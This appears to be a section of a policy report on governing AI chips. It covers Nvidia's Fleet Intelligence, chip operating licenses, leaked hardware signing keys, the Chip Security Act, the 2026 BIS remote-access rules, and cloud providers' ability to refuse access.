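The 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence are a small part of the world's AI computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 estimate that the world's total equals about 15 million H100 chips. If each GPU in Fleet Intelligence is worth two or three H100s, the service covers at most about 2% of that total, which has grown since. The new requirement will raise the number of GPUs covered, but it does not apply to American neoclouds or the large American cloud companies.

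Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The obvious penalty is commercial, since Nvidia can withhold partner status and, presumably, future chips. This seems to work on companies that want to keep buying. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a hardware supplier with customers in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped it get approval (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A smuggler who already has enough chips has no such reason to cooperate.

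Senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the cloud company Megaspeed and possible diversion. Huang (2026) replied in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that Nvidia had deployed its Fleet Intelligence tool to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

### What Fleet Intelligence lacks

Fleet Intelligence reports on chips but cannot disable them. If a GPU in Malaysia fails its daily integrity check, or its owner removes the agent and ships the machine to China, Nvidia may notice the failed check or the missing reports, and BIS may send an inspector, but the chip keeps running at full speed. Under Petrie's designs, the same chip would use up its allowance and stop, even if nobody had noticed it was gone.

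In December 2025 Nvidia said that the data coming from its chips is "read only" and that its servers cannot write anything back, Free Malaysia Today reported. The company added that its GPUs have no feature that lets Nvidia or anyone else disable them remotely. Tom's Hardware concluded that Nvidia therefore couldn't switch off smuggled GPUs even if it found them in China.

For this to become an authorization system, Nvidia's service would have to sign an operating license for each chip that passed its check and send the license back. The chip would also need the licensing firmware that Petrie proposed in 2024. Fleet Intelligence would supply the enrollment, the identity check and the connection to the customer.

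The volume of signing should not be a problem. With the six-day licenses in Petrie's firmware example, 100,000 GPUs would need about 17,000 licenses a day. Petrie's later design would issue two billion licenses a day for a million chips, or about 23,000 signatures a second, which one modern server can compute. Requiring a quorum would multiply the work only by the number of signers.

A licensing service would have to be more reliable than Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring tool. Customers lose a dashboard if Fleet Intelligence goes down for a weekend, but data centers would stop if a licensing service went down for longer than its licenses last. Nvidia would have to run the service more like a payment network, with spare sites and people on call.

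### Licenses that expire and features that unlock

Nvidia has experience with expiring licenses. Its vGPU software divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Each virtual machine borrows a license from a license server and has to renew it, by default within a day. If a virtual machine has no license, Nvidia's driver reduces its performance in stages. Customers can use a license server that Nvidia hosts or run one on their own network, which suits sites without an internet connection.

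Nvidia's vGPU licensing is an ordinary commercial practice and very close to what the governance proposals describe, with a lease that must be renewed and a throttle if it isn't. Nvidia's statement that its GPUs contain no kill switch can still be true, because the vGPU restriction is in optional software and doesn't affect customers who don't use that software. The restriction is also weak because it is in software, and hobbyists have written an imitation license server that issues leases without Nvidia's involvement. A company can tolerate this because large customers have contracts and lawyers and mostly pay. A government trying to stop a smuggler would need to put the check somewhere much harder to reach.

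Intel's On Demand scheme, introduced with its server processors in 2023, put the license check in the processor. After buying a processor, a customer could pay to activate circuits already on the chip, such as those for compressing or encrypting data. Intel issued a signed license file for that processor, the customer's software wrote the file into the processor's permanent memory, and the processor activated the feature if the signature was valid. Intel also planned to bill by use, so the processor could produce a signed record of how much a customer had used a feature.

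On Demand therefore had much of what Petrie's licenses need, although activated features did not need weekly renewal. Intel archived its public licensing code in late 2025, which suggests it has dropped the scheme. If so, the best commercial precedent shows that a chipmaker can build this kind of system, but not that it can run one at scale for long.

### How well hardware companies have kept their keys

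An authorization system is useless once anyone other than the keyholder can sign licenses. Hardware companies routinely have to protect signing keys, and three incidents since 2022 show how companies lose control of them and how hard it is to recover.

In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. It demanded, among other things, that Nvidia remove the mining limit from its gaming cards, the same limit the company had accidentally undone with a driver the year before. The leaked files included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers, along with their private keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because Microsoft exempts some old certificates to keep old hardware working. Within days, criminals were using the stolen keys to sign malware.

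No list of affected products exists for this leak because it endangered any Windows computer that accepted the old certificates, whether or not it contained an Nvidia chip. The keys remained usable after the certificates expired, though expiry should have made them worthless. Administrators could block the certificates with a Windows policy, but this protected only the machines where it was set up. There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained the key that signs GPU firmware.

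The leak at the Taiwanese computer maker MSI was worse in this respect. In 2023 the ransomware group Money Message stole and published the company's internal files. In them, the firmware security company Binarly found keys for signing firmware updates for 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware before the processor runs it. The computer's manufacturer creates the key and burns its fingerprint into fuses on the machine. Intel pointed out that the leaked keys were MSI's and not its own, but Binarly warned that some of them also affected devices from other manufacturers.

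Nobody could revoke the leaked Boot Guard keys on computers already sold, because the fuses cannot be rewritten. Those computers will accept firmware signed with the leaked keys for as long as they last.

Binarly also uncovered the third case, which it named PKfail, in July 2024. This one began more with carelessness than theft. AMI, which supplies firmware to most of the PC industry, gave manufacturers a sample platform key for testing. The platform key is the master key for Secure Boot on a PC, and whoever holds its private half can decide what software is allowed to run at start-up. AMI had labeled its sample keys with warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST", and manufacturers were supposed to replace them before shipping, but many didn't. Someone had put the private half of one key on the public code site GitHub in 2022, protected by a four-character password.

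More than 200 models from companies including Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro used that key, and Binarly found test keys in several hundred more. Some of the firmware dated from 2012. No one could cancel the keys centrally, so each manufacturer had to publish an update with a new key, and each owner had to install it. Two months later, Binarly reported that about 8% of the roughly 10,000 firmware images people had submitted to its scanning tool contained keys meant only for testing.

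Most of the owners in these cases had good reason to want a fix, because the leaked keys exposed them to attack. If an authorization key leaked, owners of AI chips would instead benefit, because they could buy or copy licenses without anyone's permission. The regulator could publish firmware with a new public key, but owners could decline to install it. License signers could normally force the update by refusing to renew licenses for the old version, but owners with a source of forged licenses would not need renewals. If the public keys were printed in silicon, as in Petrie's off-switch, even a willing owner could not replace them.

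Petrie's precautions, a quorum and separate keys for each batch of chips, would limit the damage, but neither protects the firmware signing key. If the license check is in firmware, a thief with that one key could override the check, as the chipmaker can, so the signing key would be a better target than any key in the quorum.

The record is less damning for the large chipmakers than for the PC industry. Nvidia lost old driver certificates, but computer manufacturers and their suppliers were mostly responsible for the other two failures. Chipmakers can keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that sign messages without revealing the key. These modules protect well against copying, but less well against an intruder or employee who gets the device to sign something it shouldn't. A licensing service that signs thousands of requests an hour gives such a person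 many more opportunities than a firmware key used a few times a year.

### How many chipmakers would have to take part

Nvidia can license only its own chips, so a worldwide scheme would need other companies too. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the fourth quarter of 2025 for the five chip designers that the research institute Epoch AI tracks. Like Epoch AI, it measures shipments in H100 equivalents, which express each chip's peak speed on 8-bit calculations as a number of H100s.

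| Chip designer | H100 equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 87% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 92% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 97% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 100% |

These are shares of one quarter's shipments, and they leave out smaller designers such as the Chinese company Cambricon. Shares of the chips already installed could be somewhat different, although Epoch AI also finds that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI computing power. Shipments are the more useful figure for a scheme that begins with new chips.

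Authorization by Nvidia and Google alone would cover about 87% of new capacity. That would be enough for a scheme meant to slow AI development substantially, but just short of the 90–99% cut that Buterin's soft pause calls for. Adding AMD or Amazon would raise coverage to about 92%.

Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of the TPUs it designs for itself. Google would be the chipmaker, operator and owner of these chips, so if it also held the authorization key, it would be approving its own use of them. Licenses would restrain Google only if somebody else signed them. The same is true of Amazon, on a smaller scale.

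A 99% cut would have to include Huawei's chips. Even if every new chip from the four American companies stopped, Huawei's 2.9% would keep running, which is nearly three times the 1% that such a cut allows.

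## Would US law turn chipmakers into licensing authorities?

The Chip Security Act, the US bill closest to passing, would not turn chipmakers into licensing authorities. It would require companies to help the government find diverted chips, but would not give anyone the power to stop a chip from running. Representative Bill Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs. That bill could make a chipmaker a licensing authority if chipmakers issue the licenses, but published accounts of his plan leave open who would issue them.

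### From a government order to a company key

A chipmaker could become a licensing authority without anyone deciding that it should. Legislatures often require a result and leave the engineering to industry. Suppose Congress required AI chips to stop working when their operating licenses expired, and left the details to the Commerce Department. Commerce cannot sign Nvidia's firmware and does not have Nvidia's records of which identity key belongs to which chip. The quickest way to meet a deadline would be for Commerce to write rules on who may have a license, and for Nvidia to build and run the service that applies them. Officials might plan to take over the signing later, but by then data centers would depend on Nvidia's service, so a handover would be risky.

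Congress can avoid some of this by naming the decision-maker. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes such a proposal for AI models that cost at least $100 million to train. Developers would have to build in a kill switch, but the Department of Homeland Security could order them to throttle or shut down a model, with fines of up to $20 million a day. A chip-licensing law could divide the work the same way, although a chipmaker that signs the firmware could still override the license check.

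### What the House committee passed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with Foster among the cosponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on March 26, 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. A week before the vote, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

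Under the March version, Commerce would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip that is exported, reexported or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The definition covers much more than circuits. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities.

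Huizenga's later draft gives the fullest definitions. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a version on June 28 that accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic assurances from a company that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks in which a trusted landmark server times a chip's reply;
- any other method that Commerce finds sufficiently convincing.

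The second of these is also called "attestation", but it is a company's statement about its chips, while engineers use the word for a report signed by the chip itself. Under Huizenga's draft, the statement must come from a company headquartered in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another body that Commerce considers reliable. The American company must also certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could probably meet that standard in their foreign data centers.

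Commerce chooses the mechanism. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), inspections are one of about four options in the committee's version of the bill, and any one of them is enough. Under the June draft, Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. A Microsoft data center in Germany might need only a periodic letter, while a small cloud company in Malaysia might have to answer location checks.

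The companies' main continuing duty would be to report. The March version requires Commerce to write a rule under which someone must inform BIS, its export control bureau, whenever a mechanism "fails to confirm" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, or when there are signs of tampering. A location check could easily meet the first condition, because a slow reply cannot show where a chip is. Network congestion could trigger the duty as easily as smuggling, so the rule must allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before reporting.

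Commerce may keep a register of each exported chip's location and user, but it doesn't have to. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, argues that the register should be compulsory, partly because it could later help governments verify a treaty. According to CBO, companies that make, sell or transfer these chips would have to supply information if Commerce asks for it, even if they don't need an export license.

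It is less clear which companies would have to provide the mechanism itself. CBO says the duty falls on exporters, while Bloomberg Government says it falls on chipmakers. These can be different companies, since a server maker such as Super Micro can export chips that Nvidia designed. The June draft would have Commerce clarify the question, but it exempts companies that only fabricate chips for others, so TSMC would be exempt and Nvidia could be covered.

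CBO expects BIS to need only ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. CBO does not mention running a worldwide network of landmark servers, so if Commerce chose location checks, companies would probably operate the servers and interpret the replies. The government could then come to depend on those companies even without an operating license.

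The drafts also became gentler over time. The comparison below uses Rehman's account of the first two versions and Huizenga's text for the third.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Duty to report possible diversion | Within 180 days | Rule due within 1 year | Rule may include it |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after 1 year | Due after 2 years | Due after 2 years |
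| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Commerce must, if appropriate | Commerce may | Commerce may |

The change to the reporting duty matters most here because, without it, BIS could have a legally required tracking system and still not hear about a missing chip unless it asked.

### Is the act in the final defense bill?

US law would probably turn chipmakers into licensing authorities, but its final wording is uncertain. In July, congressional leaders moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the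 defense money (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the three measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, and that they might release the text within days. By December 7, Senator Jim Banks was describing export-control legislation from several colleagues, including Tom Cotton, as "baked into" the bill, according to *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026). Cotton introduced the Senate version of the Chip Security Act, so Banks was very likely referring to that act too.

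None of this shows whether the final bill follows the March version, the June draft or a later compromise. Faisal's summary, that Commerce would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring, fits both known texts.

### What the act does not do

The act concerns where chips go after export. Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren described its purpose by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". If a chip failed a location check, BIS could seek penalties or refuse the seller's next export license, but the tag would not let it switch the GPU off.

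Foster, who cosponsored the first version of the bill, said in May 2025 that it ordered only a study of time-limited operating licenses. The June draft does not name these licenses, but it keeps a study that could cover them. Commerce would have to assess ways to prevent tampering and any other method it thought appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. The assessment would include the methods' cost, their effect on performance and what it would cost an attacker to defeat them at scale.

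Commerce could then require stronger mechanisms, but slowly. The first study is due two years after enactment, and Commerce would have up to two more years to impose any resulting requirements. If the act became law in December 2026, those requirements might not arrive until the end of 2030. On a natural reading, the first round of mechanisms could not include operating licenses, because the text limits it to techniques feasible on the date of enactment. Nobody has a working license system for AI chips yet, though Petrie's firmware version might not take long to build.

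Huizenga's June draft also says that nothing in the act should be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places.) An operating license that stops or slows an unlicensed chip would be such a mechanism, so Commerce would not have to require one, but the clause does not forbid it from doing so. A Commerce secretary who wanted operating licenses could point to the separate power to require stronger mechanisms. Nvidia could reply that Congress would hardly have mentioned kill switches if it had meant to authorize one. A court might have to decide, and the outcome would depend on whether the clause is in the final bill.

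The same draft excludes chips inside the United States from every requirement. This would make it useless for a soft pause, since it would not apply to the largest American data centers. It also excludes chips that aren't for data centers, and Commerce could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and other major exporting countries had not dealt with the problem. Remote use of chips abroad falls under a separate Commerce rule, which McQue (2026) covered in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

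### Foster's planned operating-license bill

Foster told MIT Technology Review, for an article published on November 12, 2026, that he would go further in the new year. His bill would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

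There is little detail by which to judge Foster's proposal. "Connect" might mean joining a network or linking to other GPUs, and a chip checked only when it connects could keep working for a long time afterward. Petrie's designs instead use up an allowance as the chip computes. It is also unclear whether Foster would license only exported GPUs or also those in the United States.

The accounts of the interview do not identify who would issue the operating licenses. BIS would be the obvious formal choice, since it already decides on export licenses. But it makes those decisions before a chip ships, and a computer would have to handle operating licenses for as long as the chip is in use. BIS could sign the licenses with its own authorization key, hire a contractor to sign them, or let each chipmaker sign licenses for customers on a government list.

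In his earlier writing, Foster favored splitting the key among several democracies, so he may not want a chipmaker to hold it. An American law could not create that split alone, because Congress can't order Japan or the Netherlands to take part. Congress could tell the Commerce Department to negotiate with allies, but someone would have to issue licenses until the negotiations succeeded.

No matter who issued the licenses, Foster's law would have to require chipmakers to put the right public key in their chips and keep the license check in every later firmware version. If the law only required GPUs to have valid licenses, Nvidia would decide which key to use and whether later firmware kept the check.

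### Can chipmakers comply?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

Foster's account has obvious limits because he is a cosponsor of the bill and said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to comment or confirm his account. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) repeats the magazine's observation that this private acknowledgment goes further than Nvidia's public statements. Newsroom America reports that Foster also did not ask why the company wasn't using such tools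 voluntarily.

Both sides could be partly right. The association represents many companies, and Nvidia may be able to do things that a smaller member can't. The act also permitted mechanisms other than location tracking. Companies can count chips and let inspectors into a building, so it is hard to defend calling the whole act infeasible. The March version required mechanisms only as far as practicable, and with techniques feasible at enactment, so Commerce would have had weak grounds for demanding something impossible.

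Nvidia has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, which weakens the association's claim that location tracking is infeasible. The complaint that it is "untested" is fairer, because Fleet Intelligence works with customers who install its software, while the act is aimed at people who would try to falsify their chips' location.

The official cost estimate does not resolve the dispute either. CBO found that the act's new mandate on private companies, a duty to supply information, would cost less than $214 million a year. It left out the cost of the security mechanisms because federal budget law does not count the conditions for getting an export license as mandates.

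The dispute is also about tracking, so Foster's quotation isn't evidence that Nvidia thinks it could run operating licenses, which would require much more of the company.

### Where duties leave room for judgment

The Chip Security Act gives most of the discretion to Commerce, which chooses the mechanism, decides which foreign bodies are reliable enough to vouch for chips, and may later impose stronger requirements. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, likewise told senators on December 3 that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully.

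Companies would still make some judgments. If Nvidia ran the landmark servers, its engineers might decide how slow a reply had to be to count as a failed check, and how long a customer had to fix a faulty connection before BIS heard about it. American cloud companies might vouch for their own chips. These choices affect who is investigated, and a company could abuse them to protect a good customer. But they are not authorization, because they give no company a new way to switch a chip off. The most a chipmaker could do under the act is refuse to sell, which it can already do.

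The same kind of judgment would have greater consequences under an operating-license law. If Nvidia had to issue a license to every customer on Commerce's list, and customers could appeal quickly to Commerce when it didn't, Nvidia would have little discretion. If the law instead fined Nvidia for licensing a smuggler's chip but not for refusing an honest customer, Nvidia would have good reason to refuse anyone who looked doubtful. Banks already behave this way under money-laundering laws, closing the accounts of whole groups of customers who seem too risky, rather than checking each one. Nvidia would then be deciding which data centers could run, even though the law formally gave it only a duty to issue licenses.

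## Could cloud providers grant or refuse access instead?

Cloud providers can grant or refuse access to the chips they own and rent out, and they don't need an authorization key to do it. They can close a customer's account or cap the number of chips the customer uses, and the change takes effect within minutes. But they can't do this for chips that other companies and governments run for themselves, and a customer whom one provider refuses can often go to another.

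### Refusing without a key

When a customer rents a GPU, the provider's software starts a virtual machine on one of its servers. The customer gets a login but never physically holds the chip. If the provider suspends the account, the software stops the virtual machine and the chip becomes available to another customer. Some neoclouds rent out whole physical servers, which gives customers more control over the software, but the provider can still disconnect the network or the power.

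Providers can also limit a customer without cutting it off. Amazon, Google and Microsoft set quotas on how many GPUs an account may run at once, and customers who need more have to apply. These quotas exist mostly to ration scarce machines and limit fraud, but a government could ask a provider to use them to cap a customer's computing power.

A cloud provider can use its control over accounts to stop a chip at once, without new chip hardware, a firmware update or help from the chipmaker. Petrie's licensing schemes are slower, because a chip may run for days after the authorizer stops renewing its license.

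The provider can also undo the decision just as quickly, so account control is a poor guarantee to outsiders. A quorum of key holders has to agree before a chip runs, whereas one company can restore an account or make an exception for a favored customer without telling anyone. Contracts also limit refusals, because the largest AI developers lease computing power for years at a time, and a provider that cut one off without legal grounds could owe very large damages.

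### What a provider can see

To bill a customer, a cloud provider has to know who opened the account, who pays, which chips the customer used and for how long. It can also see where logins come from and how much data moves over its network. Its information about the customer's identity is the least reliable, because a company name and a working credit card may be enough for a small order, though someone who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate a contract.

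A cloud provider can use the number of chips and the rental period on a customer's invoice to calculate the most computation the customer could have done. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 10,000 of them rented for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 10^25. Even with faster 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the total could not reach 10^26, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run.

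Cloud providers have a harder time telling what kind of work the chips are doing. Training a large model usually keeps a fixed group of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic among them, while the load from serving a finished model to users rises and falls with demand. A provider can often tell the two apart from power use and network traffic. Newer training methods make this harder because the model generates huge numbers of answers during training, and a customer could also disguise one kind of work as the other.

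The provider cannot tell from any of this whether a model is for drug discovery or cyberattacks. To find out, it would have to read the customer's code, data or outputs, which its contracts usually restrict. Confidential computing, whose attestation on the H100 Gu and colleagues studied, is meant to prevent the provider from reading them.

### The 2024 case for intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the main argument for having cloud providers grant or refuse access. It proposes that providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They would secure the models and data on their machines, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers do, and enforce rules against violators.

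Cloud providers already collect most of the necessary information, and Heim and colleagues argued that providers could estimate the type and size of a workload without confidential data. A regulator could therefore ask only about very large training runs. The provider could also act on what it found, unlike a regulator that has only a developer's written report.

Under this proposal, cloud providers would be closer to clerks than key holders, since the government would set the rules. The arrangement would also have to become international, because customers could otherwise rent computing power from providers in countries with no such rules.

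US policy was moving in this direction at the time. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models with potentially dangerous capabilities. Commerce had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025. The customer checks that came back in late 2026 had the narrower purpose of keeping computing power from Chinese companies, whatever those companies were building.

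### The remote access rules of November 2026

For years, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent one in another country. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

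The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It gets around the old opinion by regulating the chips instead of the rental. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a group of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

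The rule also requires a data center's owner or operator to get a license if the data center starts selling large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this applies even if the owner took no part in the original sale. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

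The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. This is small by the standards of AI development. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision.

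According to Morrison Foerster, operators must add up capacity across data centers that are networked to work as one. This makes it harder to split a large order among one company's data centers. A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, none of which would know about the other rentals. That would be awkward for a single training run, whose chips have to exchange data quickly, but workable for serving a model to users.

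Data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. Not asking doesn't protect them, because US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

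The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. Whether the exemption applies depends on what the chips are doing, which ownership checks cannot show. If a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 GPUs for recommendations and then trains a language model on them, the provider may notice a change in traffic. Otherwise, it would have to trust the customer or inspect the work.

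The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports. They are not exempt from the rule on serving Chinese customers. Microsoft could ship GPUs to its own data center in Malaysia without a license, but it would need one if it intended to rent a thousand of them to a company in Shenzhen.

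BIS therefore decides who may have large amounts of computing power, while the providers identify their customers and turn away those without approval. No chip checks a signature, but a provider that ignores the rule faces legal trouble and difficulty buying more chips. The rule may also cause more refusals than it requires, because a small provider might decide that tracing a customer's ownership costs more than the customer is worth. Rudometkin, the hardware sales executive, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

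Political support for the rule is uneven. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's official term for AI, credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to publish. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the threshold.

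### Nvidia as a check on the cloud

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it was implementing the remote access rules worldwide. Stanciuc notes Bloomberg's view that the company's new compliance program, which includes this step, is a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls. The restriction on serving Chinese companies already applies to foreign data centers everywhere, and Nvidia did not explain what "worldwide" adds. The word may mean that Nvidia will ask every cloud customer about its tenants, even in countries where the chips themselves need no license.

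This makes the chipmaker a supervisor of cloud providers. A provider that can't satisfactorily explain who its customers are may not get its next shipment. But Nvidia can't directly see who rents its chips. Even with Fleet Intelligence installed, a GPU in Kuala Lumpur can pass every check while an engineer in Shanghai uses it. Nvidia also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but inspectors who count servers won't find out who is logged in to them. Nvidia therefore has to rely largely on the provider's records.

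Nvidia also supports legislation to give the rules a firmer legal basis. One candidate is the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote use directly, rather than through chip exports. This matters for data centers inside the United States, which the present rule appears not to cover because their chips are never exported. The House had already passed the bill by November 12, when Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that it or something similar would probably advance.

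### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Providers sometimes refuse service under their own policies. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services it sold to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Sanctions have led providers to cut off customers in other cases, but no government had ordered Microsoft to do this.

The cause was an investigation that the Guardian published on August 6, 2025, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. They reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft employees had been protesting for months against the company's work for the Israeli military. In May, Microsoft had said its reviews found no evidence that anyone had used its technology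 to harm people in Gaza.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but kept its other business with the ministry, including cybersecurity work.

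Smith said the reviewers had not looked at the customer's content. They relied on Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. These records were enough to justify a refusal, but only after journalists told the company what to look for. Microsoft had been billing for the storage all along but could not tell from the bills what was stored.

Unit 8200 also had time to prepare. The Guardian reported that the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data center within days of the August article, well before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. Moving the data took work, but Unit 8200 could do it because Microsoft controlled only its own machines. Changing providers would not avoid a chip-level license requirement if every chipmaker's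 products needed a license from the same authorizer.

The case is weaker evidence about AI chips than it may seem, because much of it concerned storage, which is easy to buy elsewhere. A developer that lost access to 100,000 GPUs might wait many months for replacements, so a refusal by one large provider could effectively pause its work even if every competitor were willing to help.

### Who owns the chips

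A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the total, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned more than 60%. All five are American, and all except Meta run large cloud businesses. To reach most AI developers through their providers, a regulator would have to deal with only a handful of companies.

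This concentration is not enough for Buterin's soft pause, because even if the five companies turned off every AI chip they owned, the cut would fall well short of 90%. The figures also include chips that the companies own but don't rent out. Meta bought its chips mainly for its own products, and the cloud companies use many of theirs for their own products too.

Cloud providers cannot cut off a company or government that runs its own chips. American national laboratories, for instance, own the supercomputers on which they simulate nuclear weapons. American cloud providers also cannot cut off chip owners in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there, citing data from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip production and shipments. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server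 and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s. Chinese cloud companies can refuse customers too, but they would do so under Chinese law.

Resellers pose another problem. CoreWeave, for example, earned most of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, which sells computing power to others. CoreWeave knows that Microsoft is using its chips, but not necessarily which of Microsoft's customers are. If it cut off Microsoft to stop one of those customers, it would cut off the others too. Each company in such a chain has to rely on the next one to check its own customers.

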